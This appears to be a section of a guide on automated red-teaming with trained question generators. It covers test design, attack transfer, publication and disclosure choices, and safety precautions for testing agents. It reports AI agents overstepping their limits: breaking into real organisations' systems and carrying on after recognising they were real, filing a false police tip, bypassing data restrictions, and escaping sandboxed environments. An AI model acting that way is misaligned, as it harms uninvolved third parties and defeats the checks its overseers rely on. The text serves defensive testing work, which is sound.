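The developer also needs a second generator that has a different starting model and reward and plays no part in the training. Its questions provide the different-generator test. After training, the developer can train the original generator further against each copy of the target, using the same number of updates for each. If the failure rate soon returns to its old level, as it did in the experiment by Diao and colleagues, the target's training has mostly moved the failures elsewhere.

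Bartolo and colleagues' procedure would work well for the human test. They assigned people to models at random, hid which model each person faced, paid for confirmed successes and limited how many questions one person could contribute.

Suppose the original target fails 40% of the withheld time-zone questions, the copy trained on hard questions fails 25%, and the copy trained on ordinary questions fails 33%. The hard questions then account for only 8 of the 15 percentage points of improvement. With 1,000 test questions, the 95% margin of error on that 8-point difference is about 4 points. This margin reflects only the choice of test questions, so the developer should also repeat the training several times with different random settings. Kaushik and colleagues ran each of their experiments ten times.

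The real-use test requires the most data because failures are rare and the changes may be small. If the original target fails 2% of real questions, a tester needs about 14,000 random questions for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 2.5%. Giving both versions the same questions reduces this number considerably, since only the questions that exactly one version gets wrong affect the comparison. A random sample might contain too few cases of excessive refusal to reveal the problem, so a tester can check for it with a separate set of harmless questions that resemble the training attacks.

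If the copy trained on hard questions improves only on new questions from the same generator, the developer has fixed just one particular failure. The fix may be worth keeping if the failure is dangerous and the copy does no worse on the sample of real use. If the copy also improves on the withheld failure types, the developer has a reason to run more rounds.

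## Misuse of the generator and harm done during testing

A generator that has learned to write leap-day questions is of little use to anyone but a tester, since someone who stole it could do little more than make the target model look bad at dates. A generator trained to draw out harmful replies, or to make an AI agent disobey its user, is more dangerous because attackers want the same prompts that testers do.

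Some generators are meant only to find errors but can also produce harmful material. If a generator elicits false medical claims, someone could use those claims as misinformation without changing them. A generator that finds inputs on which a program fails may also find a security hole. The developer therefore has to consider what someone could do with a successful question.

### Why the questions work elsewhere

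A tester usually trains the generator against one target, but the questions often work on others. Some prompts that Li and colleagues developed against a small Llama model also worked on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Attacks can also carry over from a simulation to a live system. GPT-Red practised on a simulated vending-machine agent and then manipulated the real one in OpenAI's office. An attacker can therefore search for attacks in private and send the real system only those that succeeded. Rate limits and account bans do little against this, because they rely on seeing many failed attempts.

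Some of these generators are also cheap to run. Hong and colleagues' had 137 million parameters, which an ordinary laptop can handle.

A large collection of successful questions is almost as sensitive as the generator that wrote them, because anyone who has the collection can use it to fine-tune a new generator, as Perez and colleagues did.

### Whether searching first protects the model

Perez and colleagues argue that developers can use a generator to find and fix harmful behaviour before release. They cite Microsoft's chatbot Tay as an example of what happens otherwise. Microsoft took Tay down after users got it to send racist and sexually charged tweets to more than 50,000 followers. The company had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had overlooked the one those users tried.

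The developer can search for weaknesses before anyone else has access to the model, make as many queries as it can pay for, and retrain the model afterwards. But the attacker needs only one success. Suppose a model has 1,000 separate weaknesses and an attacker has a 1% chance of finding each one. The attacker is almost certain to find at least one. If the developer fixes 950 of them, the attacker still has a $1 - 0.99^{50}$, or about 40%, chance of finding one of the rest. The developer would have to fix 990 to reduce this to about 10%.

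This calculation assumes that the remaining weaknesses are no harder to find than the ones the developer fixed. That is too pessimistic if the attacker searches the way the developer did, since the developer will have fixed the weaknesses that are easy to find that way, but it is about right, or even optimistic, if the attacker searches differently. The Next Web's *OpenAI built an AI super-hacker to break its own models* reports that GPT-Red is weak at long exchanges and at hiding instructions in images, and that human testers still catch things it misses. An attacker who specialises in either would gain little from GPT-Red's attack methods, and OpenAI's training against GPT-Red would do less to stop them.

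An attacker would also reuse the best attacks instead of average ones. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks, but according to The Next Web, the share of GPT-Red's strongest attacks that worked on GPT-5.6 was just under 23%. (The two figures may cover different kinds of attack.)

The argument is a good reason to search for weaknesses, because a developer who doesn't search leaves them all in place, but it doesn't show that a model is safe after the search. Perez and colleagues describe the method as a complement to manual testing and say it won't find every critical oversight. A developer also needs to limit the damage when an attack succeeds, for example by requiring a person's approval before an agent spends more than $20.

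### What to publish

If a developer publishes a generator, others can check the results and repair their own models. Nobody outside OpenAI can rerun GPT-Red, so readers cannot verify its success rates. *AVISE* (2026), which describes a framework for testing the security of AI systems, argues that if researchers stopped publishing red-teaming tools, only malicious people would have sophisticated ones.

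That argument depends on attackers getting comparable tools anyway. For a generator with 137 million parameters and a published recipe, they probably will. GPT-Red would be harder to reproduce because its training took so much computing power. An OpenAI researcher quoted by The Next Web said that a person couldn't easily train such an attacker. Keeping GPT-Red private therefore denies attackers a tool they would struggle to build, at least until computing gets cheaper.

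*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) recommends judging a release by whether it merely documents a weakness or materially reduces the effort, expertise or resources needed to exploit it. This test is more useful than a general preference for openness or secrecy. The paper also recommends considering how severe the weakness is, whether it transfers to other models, whether attackers could use it at scale and whether anyone can patch it. Patching is the main difficulty with open-weight models, because a developer can't repair copies that people have already downloaded. Public reports can still include overall results, model versions, broad categories of attack, scoring methods and sanitised examples.

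Recent projects differ in what they publish and what they withhold. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) tested whether AI agents could exploit software flaws that were not yet public. The researchers reported the flaws privately, then published anonymised outcomes and aggregate analyses but withheld the targets, the exploit instructions and the raw records. They acknowledge that this makes the experiments harder for others to rerun.

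*Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (2026) did nearly the reverse. It released two small sets of test prompts (17 and 60) and four artificial applications to try them on, but withheld the software that runs the tests. The prompts used known techniques and would need adapting before they worked on a real application. This choice is reasonable for prompts that people wrote from public sources, but it would be a poor one for a trained generator's output, because there the prompts are the dangerous part.

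*AutoRed* (2025), a framework for generating adversarial prompts, released a dataset only to people who agreed to a responsible-use policy, after filtering out unsafe, highly sensitive or illegal content. An agreement deters careless users, but it won't stop someone who is willing to lie, and any recipient can repost the whole file. The filter probably prevents more harm, though it also removes some of the cases developers would most want to test.

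Researchers can warn the affected developers before publishing anything. *AVISE* recommends coordinated disclosure, the usual practice in computer security, in which the finder of a flaw gives the vendor time to fix it before publication. Zhou and colleagues told the model providers about the weaknesses that AutoRedTeamer found before they published. Coordinated disclosure is harder with language models than with ordinary software, because a fix may require another training run and an attack may also work on other models whose developers the finder has not thought to contact.

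### How published questions wear out

Even harmless questions become less useful for testing once they are public, because developers collect training text from the web, and that text may include the questions and their answers. If a target fails 30% of a generator's new questions but has memorised the answers to 400 of the 1,000 published ones, it will fail only 18% of the published set, even though it is no more reliable for its users.

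A tester can detect this by publishing a random half of the questions and keeping the rest private. With 1,000 questions in each half, failure rates of 18% and 30% differ by far more than chance would explain. The private half can also leak if the tester sends it to a commercial model whose provider trains on customers' queries.

Someone with a generator can replace published questions with new ones, which isn't possible with a fixed exam. But if a developer has trained the target on thousands of the published questions, the target may have learned patterns in the generator's questions, which would make the new ones too easy as well. In that case the tester needs a different generator, preferably one whose questions have never been public.

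### Accidents when the target can act

If a target model only writes text, any dangerous answer it gives during a test stays in the tester's files. If the target is an agent with a browser or an email account, its errors can affect people who have nothing to do with the test.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes several such cases. Claude models exploited a flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. One form was on a police website for tips about unsolved murders. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) reports that the police learned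 of the false tip from Anthropic on 7 October.

Anthropic then switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that new monitoring tools reliably catch such behaviour, according to Rijo's *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (2026). Rijo also points out that the report omits the number of incidents and the number of transcripts reviewed, so readers can't work out how common these actions are.

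*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes more serious accidents, which came to light over the summer. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had broken into a real organisation's systems. Three organisations were affected. The instructions said the environment was a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. In four of the runs, the fictional company Claude was supposed to attack shared its name with a real one, and Claude reached a database containing several hundred rows of the real company's data. In all four, the model eventually recognised that the system was real and carried on. In a different test, a newer model stopped when it reached the same conclusion.

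The first review missed a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company found this incident while collecting transcripts for an outside evaluator, then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe.

The UK's AI Security Institute deliberately allowed internet access in separate tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. The institute no longer allows internet access by default in its cyber tests.

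In all of these cases, the models were taking ordinary tests or doing internal work, not answering a generator trained to maximise errors. Such a generator could make these accidents much more frequent, because it is rewarded when an agent does something like send a false report or break into a server. A training run like Padmakumar and colleagues' could take some 870,000 queries. If an agent with real tools took a harmful action once in 10,000 attempts, a run of that size would cause about 87 harmful actions, even if the generator did not improve during training.

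### Precautions for testing agents

The main precaution is isolation. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic asks outside testers to run cyber evaluations with no internet access by default, allowing only a connection to the model itself, and to verify this before every evaluation. Anthropic says it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment, and that layer failed.

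Isolation can fail even without a configuration mistake. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a sealed test environment through a previously unknown flaw. *Securing our frontier model training environment* (OpenAI, October 2026) describes how the company moved to offline environments and then had its strongest models attack them. The models found ways out of hardened virtual machines and new routes to the internet. A tester with a strong target should have it attack the test environment, under close supervision, before starting a long run.

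Simulated tools remove most of the remaining risk. Another language model simulates the email server or the bank and returns plausible results, so no real message or payment is sent. Anthropic tested a model this way after deliberately training it in environments where it could cheat, and the infrastructure it attacked was simulated. However, a target may behave differently if it notices the simulation. GPT-Red's success against the real vending machine suggests that a good simulation is often enough for finding failures. The tester can then reproduce a few of those failures on their own real equipment, with someone watching.

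When some tools must be real, the tester can limit what they do, for example with read-only accounts, a list of permitted addresses and a low spending cap. Anthropic also recommends a monitor that can end a run as soon as the agent leaves its permitted scope. The prompt should state that scope as an instruction, such as "You should not access the internet". In the July incidents, the prompt instead made a false claim about the environment, and the models used that claim to explain away signs that their targets were real.

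Anthropic also advises checking that every task is solvable, because agents that can't reach their goal tend to look for another way. In one of the July incidents, a model that couldn't reach its assigned target scanned about 9,000 others. A generator might learn to write impossible tasks because they lead agents to do this, so checking that its questions are sound also helps prevent accidents.

If something does go wrong, the tester has to tell the people affected, because they may not know. In the July incidents, Anthropic notified the affected organisations, or began trying to, three days after finding the breaches, but the earliest breach dated from April. Neither of the two organisations it had reached by the end of July had noticed anything. Live monitoring could have shortened the delay by three months, far more than the day or two that faster notice would have saved. Testers should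 also record which runs had network access, because Anthropic's first search missed a set of transcripts from runs that had it.

### People who read the output

Checking a judge requires people to read the target's replies, and a successful generator makes that work more unpleasant. In a random sample of 400 replies, a reviewer will read about 20 harmful ones if the target fails 5% of the time and 320 if it fails 80% of the time. Halving the margin of error requires reading four times as many replies, so the tester should decide how much precision justifies that exposure.

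The reward design also matters, because a generator rewarded for ever more extreme replies will give reviewers the most extreme ones it can find. Zhao and colleagues removed this incentive in DiveR-CT by setting a threshold above which a worse reply adds nothing to the reward. Researchers testing a training method rather than a particular model can avoid most of the problem by choosing a harmless stand-in for bad behaviour, such as using a forbidden word.

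Reviewers who do have to read the material should know beforehand what it contains and be free to decline particular subjects without losing pay. A classifier can sort replies by subject first, so that nobody comes across a description of child abuse without warning. Short sessions and access to counselling are also sensible.

### Decisions to make before training starts

It is much easier to settle these points before a working generator exists:

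- Who may run the generator, against which models, and who reviews the record of its use.
- Where to store its weights, including copies saved during training, and when to delete them.
- Who may read the successful questions and the target's replies, and how long to keep them.
- Which tools will be real, and who has the authority to stop a run.
- Whom to notify about a weakness or an accident, and how soon.
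- What to publish, what to keep private as a future test, and who makes that decision if the generator turns out to be stronger than expected.
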